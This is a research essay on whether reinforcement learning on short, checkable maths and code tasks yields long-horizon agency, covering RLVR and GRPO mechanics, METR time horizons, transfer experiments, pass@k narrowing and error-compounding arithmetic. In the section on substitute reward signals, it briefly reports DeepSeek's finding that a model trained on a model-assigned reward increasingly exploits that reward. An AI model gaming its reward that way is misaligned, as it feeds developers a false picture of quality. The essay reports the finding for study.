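# Does reinforcement learning on short, checkable tasks produce long-horizon, open-ended agency?

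## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Since 2024, AI companies have used it to make large language models, which first learn to predict text, good at solving problems in mathematics and code. Those problems are short, and another program can check the answers in seconds. Running a research project or a company takes months, and the people doing it may wait a long time to learn whether they chose well. Much of this work is also *open-ended*, meaning that it has no fixed specification or no complete automatic check of success. The question is whether training on the short problems produces competence at long, open-ended work, or whether developers have to train for that competence on long-run outcomes.

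The answer matters for risk because a system that can pursue a goal for months can do far more harm with a bad goal than one that only solves isolated problems. If training on short tasks produces that ability, it could appear before anyone knows how to make such a system's goals safe. If the ability requires slow real-world training instead, there would be more time to work that out.

### How a checker trains a model

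Researchers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A program checks the model's result, and the score is the reward. For example, the model might receive a competition problem with a known numerical answer as its prompt. It writes several separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. One complete attempt, from prompt to final reward, is an *episode*. The checker compares each final answer with the answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This score is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

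The scores then have to become changes in the model. A widely used recipe comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, who named it group relative policy optimization. It rates each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and three are correct. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.29, and each wrong one about −0.77. The update makes the tokens of the three correct attempts more likely and those of the five wrong attempts less likely. To keep the change small, the algorithm limits how much the objective can gain from shifting any one token's probability in a single update, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy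 of the model.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If one of the three correct attempts included a dead end before recovering, the update reinforces the dead end as much as the recovery. If a wrong attempt contained nine sound steps and one arithmetic error, all ten steps become less likely. This mostly averages out over many problems, since sound steps appear more often in attempts that reach the right answer. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions earned or lost the reward, and it gets harder as episodes get longer. Shao and colleagues also tried a denser reward, in which a second model scored each reasoning step.

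An attempt's advantage also depends on how many others in the group succeed. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise notes that a few correct attempts at a hard problem give a strong signal. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method needs tasks that the model already solves sometimes, and this requirement is easier to meet for a competition problem than for a month's work.

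*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known full account of such training. The model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question. Fixed rules scored each attempt by comparing mathematics answers with the known answer and running code against test cases, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's single-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training included no worked solutions. The model's answers became much longer, and in them it rechecked its work and tried other approaches. However, the starting model had already been trained on large amounts of mathematics and code, and the DeepSeek team's explanation is that it could already produce plausible solutions and the training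 reinforced the good ones.

### From problems to environments

OpenAI introduced the first prominent "reasoning model", o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 and its training recipe in January 2025. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI finds that progress on several measures sped up at about the time these models appeared, but cautions that it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and its developers did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. Attention then moved to *agents*, models that act through tools over many turns, inside a *harness*, the software that supplies the tools, prompts, memory and control loop. Training an agent requires an *environment*, which consists of a task, a setting to act in and a way of scoring the result.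 In *RL environments and RL for science*, SemiAnalysis describes the spread of this training from mathematics, which is easy to grade, to fields such as healthcare and finance, and notes that developers have to build most of the tasks from scratch.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) formalise the change in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In the older setting, the model sees a prompt, makes a single decision by giving one response a, and receives one reward r(a). Training maximises the expected value of r(a). An agent makes a series of decisions. At each step t, it sees only part of the state of the world, s_t, and takes an action a_t, which changes that state. Training now maximises the expected value of the sum Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t), where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rewards R can come at the end, along the way, or both. This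 notation doesn't limit the number of steps, but whether training still works with thousands of them is a separate, practical question.

### Three gaps

A competition problem and a project differ in at least three ways, and it is easy to run them together.

One difference is length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a task in which an agent has to repair a neural network with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the network). In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview by Daniel Filan, METR's David Rein estimates that a machine-learning engineer needs roughly eight hours to do decently well at it. The task is still programming, and a program can still score the repaired network, but it involves far more work than a competition problem.

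METR also supplies the usual yardstick for length. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR has people with suitable expertise do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and estimates where its success rate falls to 50%. The tasks run from choosing which of a few files probably holds a password, which takes seconds, through writing a short script to process a data file, which takes minutes, to many hours of research engineering. The clock is always on the human, so a time horizon of twelve hours does not mean that the model works for twelve hours. Rein's reason for using time instead of difficulty is that models can answer olympiad questions which very few people can answer and still fall over on everyday errands. Time, he thinks, is closer to the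 number of actions a task requires, and so perhaps to agency. (*Horizon* by itself is a looser word, which researchers count in steps, tokens or human hours.)

Single time-horizon estimates deserve some caution. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide partly because the test suite had few very long tasks. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. By contrast, a systematic error in those human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of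 2.3.

Checkability is another gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. This is still technical work on AI systems, but no program can tell a useful evaluation from a useless one, so METR's researchers scored the designs themselves. A task can be hard to check even when it has a definite answer. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, gives the example of a proposed route for synthesising a chemical, which someone has to test by experiment. Checking can also be slow. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), but showing whether it benefits people would take years. An agent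 has *quick feedback* when it can learn within minutes how well it is doing, and *slow feedback* when it finds out only after weeks, or never.

The third gap is domain, or how far a task is from mathematics and code. Toner's example is writing a poem that satisfies a list of constraints. The task is short and has no single right answer, and its constraints are easy to check, but it has little to do with algebra. She expects this kind of task to suit reasoning training much better than designing chemical reactions would.

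A result that crosses one of these gaps is no evidence about the other two. For example, METR's November update included tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and the models' exponential gains continued on work that a program can check. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Running a project usually requires crossing all three gaps at once.

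### Two questions, one law and three hypotheses

Toner, who writes about AI policy, thinks the near future of AI depends on two questions. Where else, beyond mathematics and coding, can developers automatically grade answers to hard problems? And how much will improvement in the auto-graded areas lead to *transfer*, which is improvement on tasks that differ from the ones in training? Automatic grading matters so much to her argument because it makes computing power the main limit on how many attempts a model gets, rather than how many its developer can pay people to grade. She guessed that developers would find automatic checks for some more fields, though only for a small part of what people want from AI, and that transfer would then let them cover much of the rest with hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples per field.

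Wei's *verifier's law*, which bears on the first question, states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable in this sense if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks. He also remarks that benchmarks which are hard to check tend not to become popular. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because a list of solved benchmarks then contains few of the tasks on which the law predicts slow progress. The conditions do not include the length of the task. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly test. The law is about what developers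 can train directly, and it does not address whether that training transfers to other tasks.

That is where the disagreement lies, and three hypotheses compete.

The first is that long-horizon competence grows from short skills. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for something close to this in his 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compares reinforcement learning to the early history of language models, which generalised poorly after training on a narrow set of texts and well after training on a broad sweep of the internet. He regards training on competition mathematics as the narrow stage and expects generalisation to follow as developers add code and many other tasks. He says models already generalise from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. Patel objects that if models are about to learn on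 the fly as people do, it is odd that companies spend so much effort building environments to teach them particular software. Amodei answers that the aim is breadth, not coverage of each skill. He is slightly unsure about unverifiable work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. His argument is about breadth and checkability, and he doesn't separately argue that short episodes suffice for long tasks.

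David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, hold that such competence needs training on long-run outcomes. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* includes their prediction that each agent will learn from one long, continuous stream of experience, as a person does. According to Antonelli's (2025) notes on *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they object that today's agents aim only for outcomes within the current short episode. People learning a language or pursuing a scientific discovery take steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even do harm at first. A model rewarded before the benefit arrives would learn to avoid such steps. If Silver and Sutton are right, Wei's law implies that the training they call for will be difficult, since long-run outcomes are slow to check and hard to collect in bulk.

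On the remaining hypothesis, training can use other signals in place of the slow outcomes. In 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described one way to do this, in a passage that Toner quotes. Developers use extra computation to get better answers from a model, then train the model to produce answers of that quality directly. This has worked for mathematics and code, where answers can be checked against some ground truth. They predicted that models would become good enough at judging more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for the same procedure to improve them at many other tasks. DeepSeek's experience in early 2025 gave some reason to doubt this. Guo and colleagues found that when a model assigns the reward, the model being trained becomes more likely to exploit that reward as training continues. They used preference-based rewards only in the last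 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final training stage.

Each of these hypotheses could be right about a different kind of work. Short skills might be enough for a week of programming, for example, but not for a year of running a company. The hypotheses do predict different results from the same experiment. Suppose developers train one model only on short tasks, a second on long episodes, and a third with rewards from a judge of its progress, then test all three on longer tasks. If competence grows from short skills, the first model's gains should carry over as the tasks lengthen. If competence needs long-run outcomes, those gains should fade and the second model should pull ahead. If substitute signals work, the third model should keep up with the second.

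## What training on mathematics and code carries to other tasks

If long-horizon competence grows from short skills, training on mathematics and code should at least help with other short tasks. Researchers can test this inexpensively by training an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on mathematics alone and measuring how its scores change in law, conversation or planning. Several groups have done this since 2025, and their results agree more than their abstracts suggest.

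### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, on other kinds of reasoning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. Most of the models that did well at mathematics did not transfer their gains to the other tasks. The best predictor of transfer was whether a model had been trained by reinforcement learning or by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. All nine models trained by imitation in the comparison got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning got better.

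Those models also differed in their data and their starting points, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model with no prior reasoning training, on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with its answers scored only against the answer key. The scores below are percentages.

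| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Planning questions (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |

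Both copies of the model learned the mathematics, but the one trained by imitation lost 27 points on following instructions. The copy trained by reinforcement learning did not get worse at following instructions, and it improved greatly in science and programming even though its training included no problems in either subject.

Reinforcement learning probably transfers better than imitation because it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues measured how far each trained copy's word choices had drifted from the original model's. On instruction-following prompts, the drift was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after one of the imitation runs. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer to *on-policy* training, which is training on text the model itself has produced. Supervised training on the model's own text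 transferred as well. Transfer therefore seems to depend on whose text the model learns from. This makes the slogan that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises, from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, too simple.

The planning result bears most directly on agents, but it is weaker than it looks. ACPBench consists of multiple-choice questions about classical planning problems, and the model never carries out a plan. Its starting score of 10.7% is below what guessing would give on any question with fewer than ten options, so some of the jump to 65.4% probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. ACPBench is also the only test in the table on which imitation did slightly better.

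The planning test also inflates the paper's main measure, the *transferability index*, which divides a model's average relative gain on a group of other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. Because the planning score started so low, its relative gain was more than 500%. On the published scores, it accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total relative gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests. The index for that group is about 80, and without the planning test it would be about 15. Training on mathematics did improve science and code scores, but the index greatly overstates the gain on a typical test.

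Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*, which compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. These averages are sensitive to individual models, though. Two coding models from the same project gained 30 and 25 points in their own field, and without them the average in-field change is slightly below zero. Outside coding, one of the two lost 23 points and the other gained 24.

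The paper's own training runs are better evidence. The researchers trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, code, or what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers fields such as law, finance and medicine. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 overall elsewhere, improving at code but getting worse at the knowledge-intensive questions. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved at mathematics and got worse in its own area, which suggests that law, medicine and finance don't form a useful single domain.

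Hu and colleagues think gains transfer between tasks whose solutions have a similar structure. To check this, they had a language model label each step of many solutions by type, such as planning, calculating or verifying, and compared the mix of steps between areas. Mathematics and code were closest, at a distance of 0.18, while code and the knowledge-intensive questions were 0.69 apart. But mathematics was only 0.29 from the knowledge-intensive questions, and gains from mathematics still did not transfer to them, so the similarity of steps explains only part of the pattern.

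The starting model also matters. Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it had less left to gain than Huan and colleagues' untrained one. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run on a small Llama model without that preparation, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 in other fields. They count this as another case of weak transfer because the gap between the two gains was almost the same as in the first run, but the 1.41-point gain in fields outside the training is still statistically significant.

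The results of the two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, training on mathematics helped with code but did little for questions that depend on specialist knowledge. Huan and colleagues' smallest gain among the reasoning tests was 2.6 points, on the healthcare exams. This makes sense, since practising mathematics doesn't teach a model which drugs interact.

### When there is no answer key

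In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked at requests that, unlike medical exam questions, have no answer key. Comparisons of this kind usually change the prompts and the scoring method together, so they varied the two separately. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The scorer was either an answer checker (a *verifier*) or a *reward model*, a second model trained on human preferences that rates the whole reply without a reference answer.

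| Training prompts and scorer | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
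| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The type of training hardly affects a model's performance in mathematics and code, but it greatly affects performance in conversation. Replacing the verifier with a reward model while keeping the same prompts adds about 4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts are mathematics, and about 13 when they are web questions, where correct replies vary more in quality. The best result needs both a reward model and open-ended prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same asymmetry, scoring 35.6 on AlpacaEval after training on mathematics with a verifier and 63.6 after training on chat with a reward model.

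Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which its developers had trained with a verifier on questions from many subjects. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, although it had been trained on 46 times as many questions. At this scale, adding more kinds of checkable question did not make the model better at uncheckable ones, which bears on Amodei's expectation that broader training will bring generalisation.

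Training on mathematics raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9, although some of that gain may be an untrained model learning to give a proper reply at all. The measure is also imperfect, because another language model judged the conversations. A second judge gave much lower scores but the same ranking.

The experiment covers only single replies of at most 3,072 tokens, with the model's extended "thinking" mode switched off, and Yin and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work. The experiment distinguishes checkable from uncheckable work, but it also does not test tasks with slow feedback, because a reader can tell within a minute whether a reply to an open-ended chat request is any good.

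### New abilities or better odds

Training on chat raised the mathematics score by 7.6 points without using any reference answers. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable at mathematics it could already do some of the time, rather than teaching it mathematics. Almost any sensible training may have the same effect.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training mainly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. As evidence, they compare *pass@1*, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, with *pass@k*, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

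Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, a model solves five of them half the time, three of them 2% of the time, and the last two never. Its pass@1 is (5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.02) ÷ 10, or about 26%. With 256 attempts, the chance of solving one of the 2% problems is 1 − 0.98^256, or more than 99%, so its pass@256 is about 80%. Training then raises the success rate on the first five problems to 80% and on one of the rare ones to 20%, but the model stops solving the other two rare ones. Pass@1 rises to 42%, while pass@256 falls to 60%. The original model overtakes the trained one at about 20 attempts per problem.

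Yue and colleagues found this pattern again and again, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and problems with images. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model from before training led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses are an obvious worry when a model has hundreds of tries at a numerical answer. But guessing can hardly get a program through a full set of tests, and the pattern held for code too. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on 25 problems from an easier benchmark, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. (The *base model* is the version from before reinforcement learning.)

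In a check of only two problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the solutions the trained model wrote, which suggests that the base model could already produce them. In the same paper, a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoner learned to solve problems that its base model could not. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised then, narrowed a model's output to solutions it could already produce. They suggest larger-scale training and many-turn interaction with an environment as ways to overcome this limit.

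Even if they are right, a higher chance of success on each attempt matters a lot, because an agent in the middle of a project can rarely make 256 attempts and keep the one that worked. But the first hypothesis would be harder to defend, because training on short tasks could then only make a model more reliable at plans it already produces occasionally. The base model would already have to be able to produce a good strategy for running a company, for example.

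One reply is that overall scores hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the overall score did not show this because the model lost the ability to solve an even larger number of other problems. On this account, the narrowing in what the model can solve is a side effect that better training might avoid.

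Pass@256 also cannot distinguish an ability that the model lacks from one that it shows very rarely. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has only about a 23% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises that success rate to one in two, the result may look like a new ability or an improvement in an existing one, depending on how many attempts the researcher samples. The distinction then matters much less in practice.

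The obstacle is still real, because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. To get around this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed it a few worked solutions from a teacher model, and then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. This confirms Yue and colleagues' finding about standard training and shows a way past that limit, but the new ideas came from the teacher. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range of problems models could solve.

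*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may explain why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, only when pre-training had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Mathematics and code fail the first condition because base models have seen so much of both. Studies on those subjects would therefore find that training makes models more likely to reach solutions they could already produce, while studies on unfamiliar artificial tasks would find new abilities. The literature divides roughly this way. Long projects might also count as unfamiliar, because the internet holds many finished products but few complete records of how people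 made them. However, it is hard to set long projects at the edge of a model's ability, as the second condition requires.

### Putting skills together

A model might also gain a new ability by combining old ones. If it can reverse a word and can shift every letter one place along the alphabet, doing one after the other is a different skill, and perhaps a new one. Yuan, Chen and colleagues used string tasks of this kind in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), and argue that reinforcement learning does teach models to combine skills they already have. They recommend giving the base model the basic skills first, then using reinforcement learning for the advanced ones. If reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills in general, this is the most promising route from skills learned on short tasks to long tasks.

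In two later papers, reinforcement learning improved a model's ability to combine skills only when the model could already combine them occasionally. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when the supervised training included some two-part chains, but it brought no improvement when the training included none, even though the model could do each part. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on strings that needed four transformations in a row. A supervised warm-up on composed examples brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the training budget of the run without a warm-up.

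The effect of training also depends on whether the problems are whole tasks or parts of tasks. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations, each acting on the result of the last. Both copies trained for the same number of steps and were rewarded only for the final answer. The first copy got better at single operations but gained little or nothing on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. The second got better at sequences and was about as good as the first at single operations. Models from two other families behaved the same way.

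He et al. give two reasons. An early mistake spoils everything after it, so a sequence requires much more reliability than a single step. And a model trained only on single steps has never worked from the states its own earlier steps produce. Their hardest task required the model to work along separate branches and then merge the results. All the copies of the model were nearly perfect at the individual operations, but the accuracy of the one trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

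Training on short sequences helped with longer ones. He et al. trained models on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested them on sizes up to 30, and reinforcement learning held up better than imitation as the problems grew. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems in ordinary mathematics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on three-part problems from 40% to 69%.

Two studies of harder problems reached different results on how well models combine skills after training. In *OMEGA* (2025), trained models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but mostly failed on problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better results in programming and attributes the difference to how the skills are joined. A programmer can often merge two working pieces of code without changing either, whereas the combined mathematics problems required a new step in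 the reasoning. In both studies, scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed an entirely different kind of solution. Results were more encouraging in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), where Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models then handled more numbers than they had practised on and expressions of unfamiliar shapes, though some lopsided expressions stayed difficult.

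The simplest version of the first hypothesis, that a model trained on separate skills will learn to combine them without further training, holds up poorly even on toy problems. A weaker version, that models trained to combine a few skills can often combine more, holds up better, but it requires developers to supply tasks that involve combining skills. In a real project, combining skills often means deciding what to do next, which is more like *OMEGA*'s problems than like merging two pieces of code.

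### From answering to acting

An agent has to reason while it does other things, such as reading a web page, clicking a button and noticing that a form has not gone through. For Amazon's *Portable Reasoning*, researchers put ordinary test questions inside web pages, where the model had to read each question and type its answer into a box. The model solved a set of school-level word problems well as plain text, but its score on them collapsed in this format. It tended to describe the input box and announce that it was about to type, without working out the answer. The mathematics was the same in both formats, so the model's difficulty was in using it while acting.

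The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to a few thousand mathematics questions inside these pages, rewarding the model only for submitting the right answer. After roughly one pass through the questions, most of the performance gap between text and web page had closed. The model also improved at web-page versions of questions on history, law, medicine and other subjects. This result led the team to add a stage of training on checkable reasoning before training on full web tasks. In the team's examples, when asked to count the reviews containing a particular word, an agent trained without that stage stopped early or scrolled aimlessly, while an agent trained with it looked for the right part of the page and checked what it found.

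This is the closest evidence here that short, checkable problems help an agent, but it has two limitations. Amazon gives no figures, so nobody outside the company can judge how large the gains were. And the first experiment did not test whether mathematics practised as text carries over to acting, because the model practised inside the interface. It may have learned to use the page while doing mathematics, then applied that skill to history. That would still be useful transfer, but it would come from practice at acting, which a later section on agent training covers.

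Reasoning training can also cause the opposite fault, thinking when the task calls for acting. Huan and colleagues asked their models to write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The copy trained to imitate mathematical solutions filled its reply with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which Huan and colleagues call overthinking. In 158 places it used words that the original model would have ranked lower, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning did so in 14. The example shows that a habit that suits olympiad problems can spread to tasks where it doesn't help, and that the training method makes a large difference. Because an email is a single reply, the example can't show how the habit would affect an agent that has to act and look at the result.

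### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that models generalise worse than people do. Much of the evidence above fits that view. A person who had learned to insert items into a list and to delete them could almost certainly do one after the other. Still, none of these experiments put people through the same training, and people come to such a task with years of practice at combining skills.

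Amodei responds to such doubts by arguing that training has so far been too narrow. Small experiments give this argument little support. The General-Reasoner result is one example. In another, Hu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive questions, and it improved only at code and got worse at the other two, though three subjects is still a fairly narrow mixture. Yin and colleagues' mixed runs are more favourable. When half of the prompts were mathematics and half were chat, with one reward model scoring both, the model kept its gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in conversation. That mixture included the kind of work the researchers wanted, and they had a way to score it.

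The small scale of these experiments limits what they can show about leading models. Most used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and little training. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs on 5,000 prompts involved about 61,000 attempts, against 5.3 million for R1-Zero, and a limit found at that scale may disappear with nearly 90 times as many attempts. The tests are also short. Apart from Amazon's web tasks, almost all of them end with a single reply, and even He and colleagues' longest problems have only about 30 operations. The experiments therefore provide evidence about transfer between domains, but very little about transfer to longer tasks.

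## How reliable short steps could add up to long tasks

Skill at short steps could make a model competent at long tasks without any new ability. If a long task is a chain of short steps, a model that makes fewer mistakes per step completes more steps before it fails. We can estimate how many more with simple arithmetic, though experiments since 2025 show where this estimate is wrong.

### The arithmetic

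Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that its steps are independent of one another, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then p^n. The half-success length is the number of steps at which this chance falls to 0.5:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

With p = 0.99 this gives about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 about 693. When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

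On a test made of single steps, a rise from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible, but it doubles the length of the tasks a model can do. This explains the title of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a paper by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). The same formula, often cited as bad news because errors compound over a long task, also means that a time horizon can keep doubling every seven months, as METR originally found, if the error rate per step halves every seven months. After the first few halvings, scores on short tests would hardly move.

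People don't finish long projects by never making mistakes, of course. They notice their mistakes and fix them. If a model catches and fixes a share r of its errors before they do damage, its failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), and the half-success length becomes:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]

A model with p = 0.99 that repairs 90% of its errors fails on one step in a thousand, so its half-success length is again 693 steps. Raising the repair rate to 95% doubles that length. The two kinds of improvement multiply, so a model that makes half as many errors and leaves half as large a share of them unrepaired can do tasks four times as long.

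Finishing a task almost every time is much harder than finishing it half the time. A model that fails once per thousand steps has a 99% chance of finishing a task only if the task is about ten steps or shorter.

### Do agents have a half-life?

METR measures task length by the time a human would take, not by the number of steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) therefore replaces the error rate per step with a *hazard rate*, the chance of failing during each minute of human working time. If the hazard rate is constant, the success rate falls with task length like radioactive decay, and the model's time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

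If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that METR's tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at repairing their errors. Ord also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

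Ord soon changed his mind about the agents, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he accepted Hamilton's (2026) evidence against a constant hazard. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp[−(t/λ)^κ]. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is smaller. Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

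The difference matters most at success rates far from 50%. If a model has a time horizon of one hour, a constant hazard gives it a 6% chance of success on a four-hour task, while a κ of 0.6 gives it 20%. But the longest task it can do with 99% reliability is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and only about 3 seconds with a κ of 0.6.

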